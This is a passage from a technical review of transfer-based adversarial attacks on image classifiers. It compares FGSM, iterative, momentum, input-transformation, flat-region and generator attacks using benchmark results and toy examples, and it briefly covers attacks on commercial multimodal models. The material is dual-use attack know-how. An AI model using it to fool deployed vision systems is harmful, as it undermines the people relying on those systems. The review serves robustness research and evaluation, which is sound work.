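| Share of all images with the true class outside the target's top five | 26 | 17 | 11 |

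On the source networks, the order was reversed. Iter-LL caused errors on at least 99% of images, I-FGSM on 73% to 79%, and FGSM on 62% to 70%. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that attacks that are stronger on their source network might transfer less well, perhaps because iterative methods overfit to that network's parameters. They didn't investigate further, but recommended single-step attacks to anyone without access to the target.

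The transfer rate exaggerates the difference. Suppose that FGSM fools the source on 40 of 100 images and the target on 20 of those, while an iterative attack fools the source on all 100 and the target on 25. The transfer rates are 50% and 25%, yet the iterative attack fooled the target more often. A weak attack fools the source mainly on easy images, and the transfer rate then leaves out the hard ones. Counting all images reduces FGSM's average lead over I-FGSM from 15 points to 5, although FGSM still leads in all twelve pairs. (These error rates include images that the target misclassifies even when clean, about 22% for Inception-v3.)

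A year later, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) used 1,000 images that all its models classified correctly when clean. With a budget of 16, FGSM beat ten-step I-FGSM in ten of twelve pairs of undefended networks, with an average success rate of 28.6% compared with 24.2%. Inception-v3 was the target in both exceptions.

They also ran I-FGSM on Inception-v3 with each number of steps from one to ten. As the number of steps rose, the attack's success rate on three other undefended networks gradually fell. Adding momentum, a running total of past gradients, largely prevented the fall. Their algorithm sets the step size to $\epsilon/T$, so runs with more steps also used smaller steps.

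### The 2026 benchmark

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that covers newer architectures. They compute the perturbations on ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, with a budget of 16/255 and, for iterative attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255. The targets are eight undefended models, including ResNet-50 itself, and five defences. Three of the undefended models are other convolutional networks and four are vision transformers. These are the success rates on the undefended models, in per cent:

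| Model | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 |

I-FGSM fooled the surrogate twice as often as FGSM, but FGSM had a higher success rate on all seven other models, averaging 28.5% against 19.6% for I-FGSM. The gap was 15 to 18 points on the convolutional networks but only 2 to 4 points on the transformers, because neither attack worked well there. The smallest gap, on PiT, is 24 images out of 1,000, so FGSM's lead across all seven models is better evidence than any single transformer result.

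FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled ResNet-50, the network that supplied the gradient. VGG-16 may be more sensitive to this kind of perturbation, or it may make more mistakes on clean images. The benchmark's formula counts every misclassified image, including any that a model gets wrong without an attack. Such images would raise both attacks' rates by similar amounts, so they would hardly affect the gaps between the two attacks.

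### Overfitting to the surrogate

The two-pixel example shows how better results on the surrogate can mean worse results elsewhere. Its loss, $a + 0.2b - 2ab$, now belongs to the surrogate. FGSM moves to $(1,1)$ and lowers that loss, while I-FGSM finds the maximum at $(1,-1)$. Let the target have the loss

$$L_{target}(a,b) = a + 0.2\,b .$$

The two models have the same gradient at the clean image, but the target has no curvature. The following table shows I-FGSM with steps of 0.25, computed on the surrogate:

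| Steps | Point | Surrogate's loss | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.075 | 0.7 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | 2.35 | 0.85 |
| 6 | (1, −1) | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| FGSM | (1, 1) | −0.8 | 1.2 |

The single step, which failed on the surrogate, reaches the highest loss possible on the target. I-FGSM corrected the change to $b$ because of the surrogate's curvature, but on the target this correction lowers the loss. The target's loss rises for four steps and then falls, while the surrogate's keeps rising. Overfitting in ordinary training follows the same pattern: errors on new data start to increase while errors on the training data still decrease. Dong and colleagues draw this analogy, treating the perturbation as the thing being trained and the surrogate models as the training data.

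How much the correction hurts transfer depends on how much curvature the models share. If the target's loss is $a + 0.2b - k\,ab$, FGSM's perturbation gives a loss of $1.2 - k$ and the refined one gives $0.8 + k$. The two are equal at $k = 0.2$, a tenth of the surrogate's curvature. The refined perturbation transfers better when $k$ is above 0.2, and the single step transfers better when $k is below 0.2, including when it is negative and the target curves in the opposite direction. If $k$ and $-k$ are equally likely, the expected loss is 1.2 for the single step and 0.8 for the refined perturbation.

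Dong and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar decision boundaries around an image, but that each also has small exceptional regions. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient greedily and can end up in one of these regions. If so, perturbations that have to work on several surrogates at once should overfit less, and they did. When Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on three undefended networks together, I-FGSM fooled the fourth on 43.5% to 72.1% of images, depending on the network held out, and FGSM on only 35.9% to 45.7%.

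The result of many steps can be specific to one network. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran I-FGSM backwards for 250 steps, which lowered Inception-v3's loss while changing the images drastically. With changes of up to 80 intensity levels, Inception-v3 still assigned about 81% of the images to their original class. The accuracy of three other networks fell below 5% as the changes grew. The procedure had kept the features that Inception-v3 used and destroyed those that the other networks used.

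### Interactions between pixels

One theory describes what a perturbation gains from the surrogate's curvature as interaction between its parts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, treat the attack as a cooperative game. The players are pixels, or regions of the image, and the reward is the increase in the loss. If $\delta^{(S)}$ keeps the perturbation only at the pixels in a set $S$, the reward for that set is

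$$v(S) = L(x + \delta^{(S)}) - L(x).$$

Write $\Delta_a(S) = v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S)$ for what pixel $a$ adds to a set $S$. The interaction between pixels $a$ and $b$ is the change in that contribution when $b$ is perturbed as well:

$$I_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\Delta_a(S \cup \{b\}) - \Delta_a(S)\big].$$

The average runs over sets $S$ of the other pixels, weighted as in the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint reward.

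With only two pixels, $S$ is empty. On the surrogate, raising $a$ alone adds 1 to the loss. Raising $a$ after FGSM's change to $b$ adds −1, so FGSM's perturbation has an interaction of −1 − 1 = −2. Raising $a$ after the refined change to $b$ adds 3, so the refined perturbation has an interaction of 3 − 1 = 2. The refined perturbation's surrogate loss of 2.8 therefore consists of 0.8 from the two pixels separately and 2 from their interaction. The target has no interaction term, so only the 0.8 transfers.

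Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that a multi-step attack produces at least as much total interaction as a single-step attack. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at the clean image. For a quadratic loss, $I_{ab} = \delta_a H_{ab} \delta_b$, and the theorem is

$$(\delta^{multi})^\top H\, \delta^{multi} \;\ge\; (\delta^{single})^\top H\, \delta^{single}.$$

These totals count each pair of pixels in both orders and also include each pixel's interaction with itself.

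The proof splits the gradient into components $\gamma_i$ along the eigenvectors of $H$, directions in which the curvature $\lambda_i$ acts independently. A single step of size $\beta$ moves $\beta\gamma_i$ along each direction. Infinitely many tiny steps with the same total size move $D_i\gamma_i$, where

$$D_i = \frac{e^{\beta\lambda_i} - 1}{\lambda_i}$$

(or $D_i = \beta$ if $\lambda_i = 0$). Where the loss curves upwards, the gradient grows as the attack advances, and the later steps go further than the first. The difference in total interaction is

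$$\sum_i \lambda_i \big(D_i^2 - \beta^2\big)\gamma_i^2,$$

and no term in this sum is negative.

That version matches the attacks by total step size, which lets the multi-step perturbation grow longer wherever the loss curves upwards. A second version gives both perturbations the same L2 norm. The multi-step attack still has at least as much interaction, because it puts a larger part of its length into the directions with the highest curvature.

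The theorem assumes a quadratic loss and infinitely many steps, without the sign function or clipping. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also assume cross-entropy and a network that behaves almost linearly near the image. These two assumptions rule out negative curvature, and therefore a negative total such as FGSM's in the example. The inequality holds without them because, if $\lambda_i$ is negative, $D_i$ is smaller than $\beta$, and the product of the two negative factors is positive. In the example, a single unsigned step of size 0.5 reaches $(0.5, 0.1)$, with an interaction of −0.10 between the two pixels. Tiny steps of the same total size lead to about $(0.53, -0.15)$, with an interaction of 0.16. The single step is again slightly better on the target, with a loss of 0.52 against 0.50.

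Leaving out the sign function is more serious. I-FGSM with steps of $\epsilon/T$ usually makes a smaller perturbation than FGSM, and halving a perturbation cuts its interaction to a quarter. So the theorem does not show that I-FGSM's perturbations had more total interaction than FGSM's in the benchmark.

The link to transfer is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues first propose it as a hypothesis, based partly on earlier findings that multi-step attacks transfer worse, so those findings aren't independent support for it. They then argue that interactions are larger when the surrogate scores one wrong class well above the others. If the surrogate ranks "dog" second for a photograph of a cat, the attack makes the image more dog-like, which helps less against a target that ranks "horse" second. The argument depends on models sharing features for each class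 but usually ranking different classes second.

Their experiments give the hypothesis better support. On 50 ImageNet images, they varied the attack's settings and stopped every run at the same L2 perturbation size. Perturbations with more interaction had less effect on the target's class scores. They also added a penalty on interactions to PGD, which raised the success rate in every pair of undefended models they tested with a single surrogate. From DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4, for example, it rose from 36.5% to 63.7%. They used the best of 100 steps for plain PGD, so the gain doesn't come from stopping that attack too early or too late. The penalty may have changed other properties of the perturbations, such as their average size under the per-pixel budget.

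### More steps or shorter steps?

The evidence for a trade-off between strength on the surrogate and transfer came from experiments, although Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote that others had "proved" it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) had already challenged how to interpret those experiments. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, they varied the number of steps and the step size separately, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. At a fixed step size, more steps increased transfer until it levelled off. With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM.

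This doesn't contradict the falling curve that Dong and colleagues found, because they shortened the steps as they added more. The two-pixel example produces both results. Going from one step to four lowers the target's loss from 1.2 to 0.9 if the step size is $\epsilon/T$, but raises it from 0.3 to 0.9 if the step size stays at 0.25. Further steps at this fixed size reduce the loss slightly in the example, whereas Zhang, Benz and colleagues saw a plateau.

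They attribute part of I-FGSM's disadvantage to the size of its perturbations. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, whereas ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ fall short of it wherever the gradient changes sign. If the sign were random at every step, pixels would move about a quarter of the budget on average. Reversals seem to be common, since Dong and colleagues found that successive steps pointed in less similar directions in I-FGSM than in the momentum version. They also suggested that larger perturbations might help explain why momentum improves transfer.

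Size cannot be the whole explanation. FGSM's perturbation already has the largest L1 and L2 norms that the per-pixel budget allows, except where pixel values reach black or white. When a long run of I-FGSM transfers better than FGSM, something other than size must therefore be responsible, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues point out. The extra steps must have produced a pattern that works better against the target as well as the surrogate.

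The 2026 benchmark can't settle the matter, because it uses ten steps of a tenth of the budget, the setting that Zhang, Benz and colleagues criticise. In the benchmark, short runs of I-FGSM transfer worse than FGSM on undefended models. Testing whether longer runs do too would require keeping the step size at 1.6/255 and running the attack for, say, 100 steps. Results from Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap might nearly close. Their PGD attack, with up to 100 steps of 2/255 on ResNet-152, fooled VGG-16 on 51.6% of images and Inception-v3 on 28.1%. Both rates are well above the benchmark's for I-FGSM and a little below those for FGSM, but the surrogate and the images were different.

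Results in the appendix of Dong and colleagues also count against a general rule that plain iteration reduces transfer. They repeated their test with an L2 budget, using the gradient's values instead of its signs. The single-step and ten-step attacks each averaged about 42% success over the twelve undefended pairs, and each did better on six. The ten-step perturbations could not have been larger than the single-step ones, since ten steps of a tenth of the budget use the whole budget only if they all point the same way. More steps did not reduce average transfer here, perhaps because pixels with tiny, unstable gradients hardly change when the attack uses gradient values.

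### The loss and the measure of success

In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the choice of loss affected transfer more than the number of steps did. I-FGSM and Iter-LL took the same number of steps of the same size, but the targets' average error rate was 46% for I-FGSM and 31% for Iter-LL. Going from FGSM's one step to I-FGSM's 20 lowered the error rate by only 5 points. Much of the apparent inverse relationship between strength and transfer therefore comes from Iter-LL's loss, which pushes each image towards a single unlikely class. The features that make the surrogate choose that class may have little effect on another network.

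Zhang, Benz and colleagues find a milder form of the same problem in ordinary cross-entropy. Take three classes to which the surrogate gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, with the true class first. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $(-0.36, 0.29, 0.07)$, so the attack favours the runner-up over the third class by about four to one. That is a quick way to cause an error, but it relies on the surrogate's second choice. Their alternative subtracts the average cross-entropy over all $K$ classes:

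$$L_{RCE} = L(f(x'), y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f(x'), k).$$

Its gradient in the same case is about $(-0.67, 0.33, 0.33)$, which lowers the true class and raises the other two equally. They report that this loss produces stronger attacks on both the surrogate and other models. This fits the interaction theory, in which poor transfer also comes from the surrogate's bias toward one wrong class.

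They judge strength by the rank of the true class after the attack, which they call the interest class rank. An attack ordinarily counts as a success as long as the true class is no longer first. On the target models, 20 steps of I-FGSM pushed the true class to about 15th place out of 1,000 with steps of 1/255, and to about 40th with steps of 4/255. More steps moved the true class further down on both the surrogate and the targets, which is the basis for their claim that stronger attacks transfer better.

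This evidence compares only shorter and longer runs of I-FGSM, so it doesn't show that any attack that does better on the surrogate will also do better on the target. When Kurakin and colleagues counted only images whose true class had dropped out of the top five, I-FGSM succeeded about 74% of the time on the source networks, compared with 47% for FGSM. On the other networks, I-FGSM succeeded 17% of the time and FGSM 26%, a wider gap than under the ordinary measure. Their I-FGSM runs had only 20 steps of one intensity level, and longer runs might have done better.

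In targeted attacks, iterated perturbations transfer better than single-step ones, because a single step rarely produces the chosen class on any model. Dong and colleagues tested this with a budget of 48 and perturbations computed on six networks together. FGSM produced the chosen class on at most 0.5% of images, both on the six surrogates and on undefended networks outside the group. On those outside networks, I-FGSM with 20 steps succeeded on 3.3% to 9.0% of images. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues allows 300 steps for targeted attacks, compared with 10 for untargeted ones.

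## What makes extra steps help transfer?

A perturbation can fit its surrogate too closely, which Dong and colleagues compared to a network overfitting its training data. They concluded that techniques that help a network generalise to new data should also help a perturbation transfer to new models. Researchers have since adapted several of these techniques, including momentum, data augmentation and a preference for flat regions of the loss. They all change the gradient that the attack follows at each step, and with most of them a ten-step attack transfers better than a single-step one.

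### Momentum

Momentum adds each new gradient to a running total $g_t$ and moves along the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The total starts at zero. The attack, called MI-FGSM, divides each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, so that no single step dominates the rest, since raw gradients vary a good deal in size. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. At $\mu = 0$ the attack is the same as I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$ every past gradient counts equally. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in ten-step attacks computed on Inception-v3 and found that transfer peaked at around 1.

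Suppose that one pixel's gradient alternates between 3 and −2 over ten steps. I-FGSM moves the pixel alternately up and down, leaving it where it started. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals of the gradient are 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7 and 5. All are positive, so the pixel rises at every step and ends at the edge of the budget. These rapid reversals probably come from fine detail in the surrogate's loss that other models don't share, while the average direction is more likely to be shared.

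The direct evidence for this account is that successive perturbations had a higher cosine similarity with momentum than without it, averaged over 1,000 images. This shows that the path was steadier, but not that steadiness improved transfer. Momentum also moved the pixel in the example further from its original value, and larger perturbations may transfer better for that reason alone, as the previous section noted. But size can't be the whole explanation, because momentum also beat FGSM, which changes the image at least as much. Across the twelve earlier pairs of undefended networks, the average success rate was 28.6% for FGSM and 52.4% for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM still fooled the surrogate on at least 98.5% of images.

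Momentum also works well with several surrogates. In tests by Dong and colleagues that used three surrogates at once, adding momentum to I-FGSM raised the success rate on a fourth network by 16 to 26 percentage points, to between 69.6% and 87.9%. They used momentum and multiple surrogates to win both attack contests at a machine-learning conference in 2017.

Momentum filters out gradients that keep changing sign, but it doesn't help when the surrogate's gradient consistently points in a direction that the target's gradient doesn't. The two-pixel surrogate from the previous section, with loss $a + 0.2b - 2ab$, is an example. From the second step on, its gradient always pushes $b$ down, and MI-FGSM with $\mu = 1$ visits exactly the same points as I-FGSM.

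### Averaging over neighbouring points

Momentum combines gradients from points the attack has already visited. Variance tuning instead uses gradients from points around the current one. Wang and colleagues define the gradient variance $V(x)$ as the average gradient over a neighbourhood of $x$ minus the gradient at $x$ itself. The attack adds this to the current gradient, so the gradient at $x_t$ cancels out:

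$$\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y) + V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_{x'} L(f(x'), y)\big].$$

What remains is the average gradient over the neighbourhood. VMI-FGSM puts this average into the momentum formula in place of the single gradient.

A one-pixel example shows how averaging the gradient can help. Let the surrogate's loss be $a + 0.3\sin(10a)$ and the target's loss be $a$, where $a$ is the change to the pixel and may be at most 1. The surrogate has the same overall slope as the target, with a ripple added. Its gradient, $1 + 3\cos(10a)$, is negative at 39% of points. Starting from 0, I-FGSM with steps of 0.1 climbs to 0.2, where the gradient is negative, and then moves back and forth between 0.1 and 0.2. If the attacker averages the gradient over the width of one ripple, about 0.63, the cosine cancels and the gradient is 1 everywhere. Ten steps then bring $a$ to 1, where the target's loss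 is at its maximum and the surrogate's loss is also higher than at 0.2.

Averaging removes only features narrower than the neighbourhood. In the two-pixel example, the surrogate's gradient changes at a constant rate, so its average over any symmetric neighbourhood equals the gradient at the centre, and the attack would overfit as before.

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 34.3% on the seven other undefended models. Variance tuning raised this to 54.6%. GRA, which also averages over neighbours and penalises pixels whose gradient changes sign between steps, reached 71.7%.

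### Transforming the input

An attacker can also vary the image in ways larger than a small shift in pixel values. Let $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_N$ be random transformations, such as resizing or rotating. At each step the attack computes

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\big(f(\varphi_i(x_t)), y\big)$$

and moves the untransformed image along this average. A network that receives a transformed image amounts to a slightly different function of the original, so every transformation supplies a rough substitute for an additional surrogate. A perturbation that works only because a pattern falls on one exact position in the network's grid will fail on a resized copy, and its contribution to the average will be small.

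DIM, the first attack of this type in the benchmark, resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size. SIM averages gradients over copies of different brightness. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces L2T, which learns which transformations to use during the attack. L2T keeps a probability for each of a hundred operations. At every step it draws ten sequences of two operations, computes a gradient for each, and updates the image with their average. It then raises the probability of operations that produced a higher loss on the surrogate.

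The L2T results suggest that the extra computation from using more gradients per step accounts for only part of the gain. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 54.3% over ten models, including the surrogate. L2T reached 75.7% with a single transformed copy per step, which uses one attack gradient per step, the same as MI-FGSM. Ten copies raised this to 90.0%.

Variety alone isn't enough either. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned probabilities with a random choice of operations, the rate fell to 52.4%, slightly below that of MI-FGSM without transformations. They argue that some combinations destroy so much of the image that the gradient loses the information needed for transfer.

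### Flat regions of the loss

A perturbation can reach a high loss on the surrogate at a sharp peak or on a broad plateau. Suppose the budget contains one of each. The loss is 5 at the peak but falls to 1 within a distance of 0.1 and stays there. The loss is 4 on the plateau and remains above 3 out to a distance of 0.3. An ordinary attack favors the peak because the surrogate's loss is higher there. If the target's loss surface is the surrogate's shifted by 0.2, the perturbation at the peak has a loss of 1 on the target, while the one on the plateau has a loss above 3.

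RAP looks for plateaus by maximising the worst loss nearby:

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} \;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L\big(f(x' + n), y\big).$$

The inner problem is to find the small change $n$ that most weakens the attack, and the outer problem is to raise the loss at that point. GNP and PGN penalise the size of the gradient, which is small where the loss is flat. This penalty involves the Hessian, which is far too large to compute for an image. But the attacker needs only the Hessian's effect in one direction, and can estimate that well from the difference between gradients at two nearby points. MEF uses the max-min form again and approximates the worst case with sampled neighbours.

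The next table gives the benchmark's average success rates, in per cent, on the undefended models other than ResNet-50. All attacks except FGSM took ten steps. The four input-transformation attacks include momentum.

| Attack | Gradient used at each step | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | single step | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.5 |
| I-FGSM | current gradient | 29.3 | 12.3 | 19.6 |
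| MI-FGSM | momentum | 49.6 | 22.8 | 34.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | average over neighbours | 65.0 | 46.7 | 54.6 |
| GRA | average over neighbours | 83.3 | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| DIM | transformed input | 64.8 | 40.5 | 50.9 |
| BSR | transformed input | 94.4 | 77.1 | 84.5 |
| L2T | transformed input | 93.3 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| OPS | transformed input | 98.7 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| RAP | flat region | 78.9 | 43.1 | 58.4 |
| PGN | flat region | 86.8 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
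| MEF | flat region | 93.6 | 81.6 | 86.7 |

The multi-step attacks in the table all fooled ResNet-50, the surrogate, on at least 97.5% of images, but their success rates on other models range from 19.6% to 96.5%. A multi-step attack's success on the surrogate is therefore almost no help in predicting how well it transfers.

It's unclear from the figures how much each idea contributes, because the best attacks combine several. MEF samples neighbouring points to find flat regions, and OPS, the most successful attack, uses both transformations and random perturbations. GNP, which adds only a gradient penalty, averaged 42.7%, so favouring flat regions doesn't guarantee a large gain. Not every change to I-FGSM makes extra steps an advantage, either. I-FGS²M, which takes longer steps for pixels with larger gradients, averaged 25.0%, still below FGSM.

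Wang and colleagues also point out that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM transfer less well than it does. They suspect that earlier papers left strong competitors out of their comparisons.

### How many steps are enough?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues ran thirteen untargeted attacks for up to 100 steps with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The table gives the average success rate of four of these attacks over ten models, in per cent. S²IM randomly rescales the wave patterns that make up the image.

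| Steps | SIM | S²IM | BSR | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 42.0 | 41.4 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| 10 | 66.1 | 73.4 | 83.9 | 89.4 |
| 20 | 67.2 | 72.6 | 83.0 | 91.4 |
| 30 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 82.2 | 91.5 |
| 100 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 84.1 | 94.7 |

The reported plateau for many attacks is at around 20 to 30 steps, but most of the curves are nearly flat after ten. Between ten and twenty steps, results for nine of the thirteen attacks changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

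The steep rise before that is partly due to larger perturbations. A single step of the whole budget would have fooled far more than 8% of images, so the attacks must have used a small fixed step, presumably their usual tenth of the budget. At that size, a pixel needs ten steps to reach the limit, so each step up to the tenth also allows a larger perturbation. Only the changes after ten steps measure refinement alone. Over those later steps, refinement added little to most untargeted attacks but seldom made them worse. S²IM lost 3.4 points between ten and 100 steps, while L2T gained 5.3.

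An attacker could instead use the extra computing time to average gradients over more copies at each step. For L2T, the two approaches work almost equally well. Ten steps with 20 copies each and 20 steps with ten copies each both need 200 gradients, and gave 91.1% and 91.4%. At 500 gradients, ten steps with 50 copies gave 92.6%, and 50 steps with ten copies gave 92.3%. These comparisons assume that the runs with more steps used L2T's default of ten copies. The kind of copies used seems to matter more than the number of copies or steps. After 100 steps, SIM had computed at least as many gradients as L2T had after ten, but was still 22 points behind.

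Targeted attacks behave differently and can keep improving past the usual number of steps. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a review of 164 attacks that don't need the target's gradients, tested eleven transfer attacks and measured success after every step. Researchers usually run untargeted attacks for ten steps and the few targeted ones for about 40, but most of the targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 were still improving at 40. The success rate of one of them, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when the attack ran for long enough.

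Suya and colleagues therefore recommend running an attack until its success rate levels off, and comparing attacks after equal running time rather than an equal number of steps. At equal step counts, MIDI-FGSM looked slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, a more elaborate attack. But each MIDI-FGSM step took about half as long, and MIDI-FGSM did better when both attacks were given 30 minutes per batch of images. Even its long run took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM, which mixes other images into the input.

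Unlike an evaluator, an attacker without access to the target can't see where the success rate levels off, and the surrogate is a poor guide. In the same experiments, the attacks fooled the surrogate on all images almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising long afterwards. An attacker who stopped as soon as the surrogate was fooled would lose most of the benefit of further steps. Waiting for the surrogate's loss to settle isn't reliable either. On one adversarially trained target, success peaked at about ten steps, but the surrogate's loss kept rising until the end of the run. The analogy with training suggests keeping one surrogate out of the attack and stopping when success on that model no longer improves.

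Evaluators should use other models or other images to choose the step count they report for each attack. If they pick the count that works best on the target, they use information that a real transfer attacker would lack.

### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack has to produce features that make the target model predict one particular class, which is a much narrower goal than causing any error. Zhao, Liu and Larson's *On Success and Simplicity* (2021) helped establish the practice of running such attacks for hundreds of steps. Their attack, which Wang and colleagues describe as using 300 steps, directly raises the logit of the chosen class. This objective suits a long run because the logit can keep rising after the surrogate gives the chosen class a probability close to 1, whereas cross-entropy is by then almost at its minimum.

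With steps of 1.6/255 and a budget of 16/255, a pixel can move from one edge of the budget to the other in 20 steps. In a 300-step attack, nearly all the steps rearrange a perturbation that could already have reached its full size. Gains from such long runs are therefore good evidence for refinement in the strict sense.

Wang and colleagues ran all iterative targeted attacks for 300 steps on ResNet-50, but success rates still varied widely. On the seven other undefended models, the logit attack produced the target class on an average of 14.6% of images. This may understate how well the attack transfers, because it succeeded on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50 itself, which is low for an attack with full access to the model. The self-universality attack, which also perturbs a random crop of the image, succeeded on 100% of images on ResNet-50 but averaged 5.4% on the other models. L2T averaged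 77.6%, more than any of the methods designed for targeted attacks, while OPS, by far the best untargeted attack, averaged 23.7%. Taking many steps makes a high success rate possible, but whether an attack achieves one depends largely on the gradients it follows.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) also found a few hundred steps useful against a harder kind of target in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They tested targeted transfer to six commercial multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words. An attack succeeded if a language model judged that the target model's description of the perturbed image matched a description of a different image chosen by the attacker. Average success was 69.5% after 100 steps, 85.5% after 300, 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500.

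The 16-point rise from 100 to 300 steps appeared on all six models. The dip at 400 also appeared on all six, but it averaged only three images out of 100 per model, and most of it had disappeared by 500. The figures fit a plateau from about 300 steps better than a peak followed by overfitting.

### One-pass generators in the same benchmark

If refinement were necessary for transfer, generators that produce the whole perturbation in one pass should do badly. Some of them do very well. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the generator LTP averaged 75.1% over all thirteen models. I-FGSM averaged 27.7% and OPS, the best multi-step method, 91.2%. Those averages include ResNet-50 and five defended models, so the next table separates out the other undefended ones:

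| Attack | Passes or steps per image | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | All thirteen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 1 pass | 99.0 | 78.9 | 75.1 |
| CDTP | 1 pass | 97.8 | 60.8 | 69.6 |
| DSVA | 1 pass | 90.0 | 53.0 | 58.5 |
| GE-AdvGAN | 1 pass | 86.7 | 23.8 | 52.2 |
| I-FGSM | 10 steps | 29.3 | 12.3 | 27.7 |
| L2T | 10 steps | 93.3 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| OPS | 10 steps | 98.7 | 94.8 | 91.2 |

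LTP fooled the seven undefended models on an average of 87.5% of images, slightly more than MEF or L2T. Of the gradient-based and input-transformation attacks, only OPS did better. LTP's weakness is that its success rate varies widely between models. It fooled Visformer, a transformer with convolutional features, on 98.4% of images but ViT on only 53.5%. OPS fooled ViT on 90.6%.

The pattern is similar for targeted attacks. M3D, a generator trained against two surrogate classifiers, averaged 61.9% on the same seven models, compared with 14.6% for the logit attack after 300 steps and 77.6% for L2T.

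Such attacks still rely on refinement, but it happens while the generator is being trained. Training may also protect the generator from one kind of overfitting. I-FGSM can exploit any irregularity in the surrogate's loss around a single image, whereas a generator uses the same weights for every image, so it mainly learns to exploit weaknesses that recur across many images. It can still overfit to recurring weaknesses that are specific to its surrogate, and the wide differences between generators suggest that some do.

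The training objective probably explains many of those differences. LTP trains its generator to push the surrogate's internal features for the perturbed image far from those for the original. GE-AdvGAN trains its generator with the classification loss. DSVA uses features from two transformers trained on unlabelled images, and its 56.3% success rate on ViT was the highest of the seven generation-based attacks in the benchmark.

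The benchmark doesn't include PAR-AdvGAN, so it can't show whether a generator that adds to its own output would transfer better still.

### What a fair comparison must equalise

Wang and colleagues warn that comparing different categories of attack may mislead, partly because an attacker can combine methods from several categories. They recommend comparing generators with generators and gradient attacks with gradient attacks, then testing how well the categories work together. Comparing LTP's 75.1% with I-FGSM's 27.7% goes against this advice, and the gap reflects much more than the difference between one pass and ten steps.

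Both attacks would need the same surrogate. ResNet-50 is the benchmark's default, but Wang and colleagues don't confirm that every generator trained on it. GE-AdvGAN fooled VGG-16 on 90.1% of images and ResNet-50 on only 68.1%, which would be unusual if ResNet-50 supplied its gradients. Two models with the same architecture can also have different weights. The standard software library now offers ResNet weights from a newer training procedure that are more robust than the old ones, and the benchmark's developers recommend that everyone use those.

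The attacks being compared should also use the same loss. An iterative attack that maximises the distance between internal features, as LTP's generator does, would be a closer counterpart to LTP than I-FGSM with cross-entropy. Access to data is harder to equalise, because a generator learns from a large collection of images, while I-FGSM needs only the image it is attacking. An evaluator can at least report how much data the generator used and test the generator on images from a different source.

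Comparisons of computation should count gradients, including those used in training. If a generator needs a million gradients to train and an iterative attack uses 100 per image (ten steps with ten transformed copies each), the two use the same amount of computation at about 10,000 images, ignoring the small amount needed for the generator's own passes. On a test set of 1,000 images, the generator uses ten times as much computation as the iterative attack, and on a million images about a hundredth as much. Comparisons among iterative attacks should also count gradients rather than steps, since ten steps of L2T use ten times as many gradients as ten steps of MI-FGSM.

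Researchers should also save the perturbed images in a standard format before testing them, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Steps of 1.6 intensity levels leave pixels at fractional values, which an attacker can't save in such a format, and some papers measure success before rounding.

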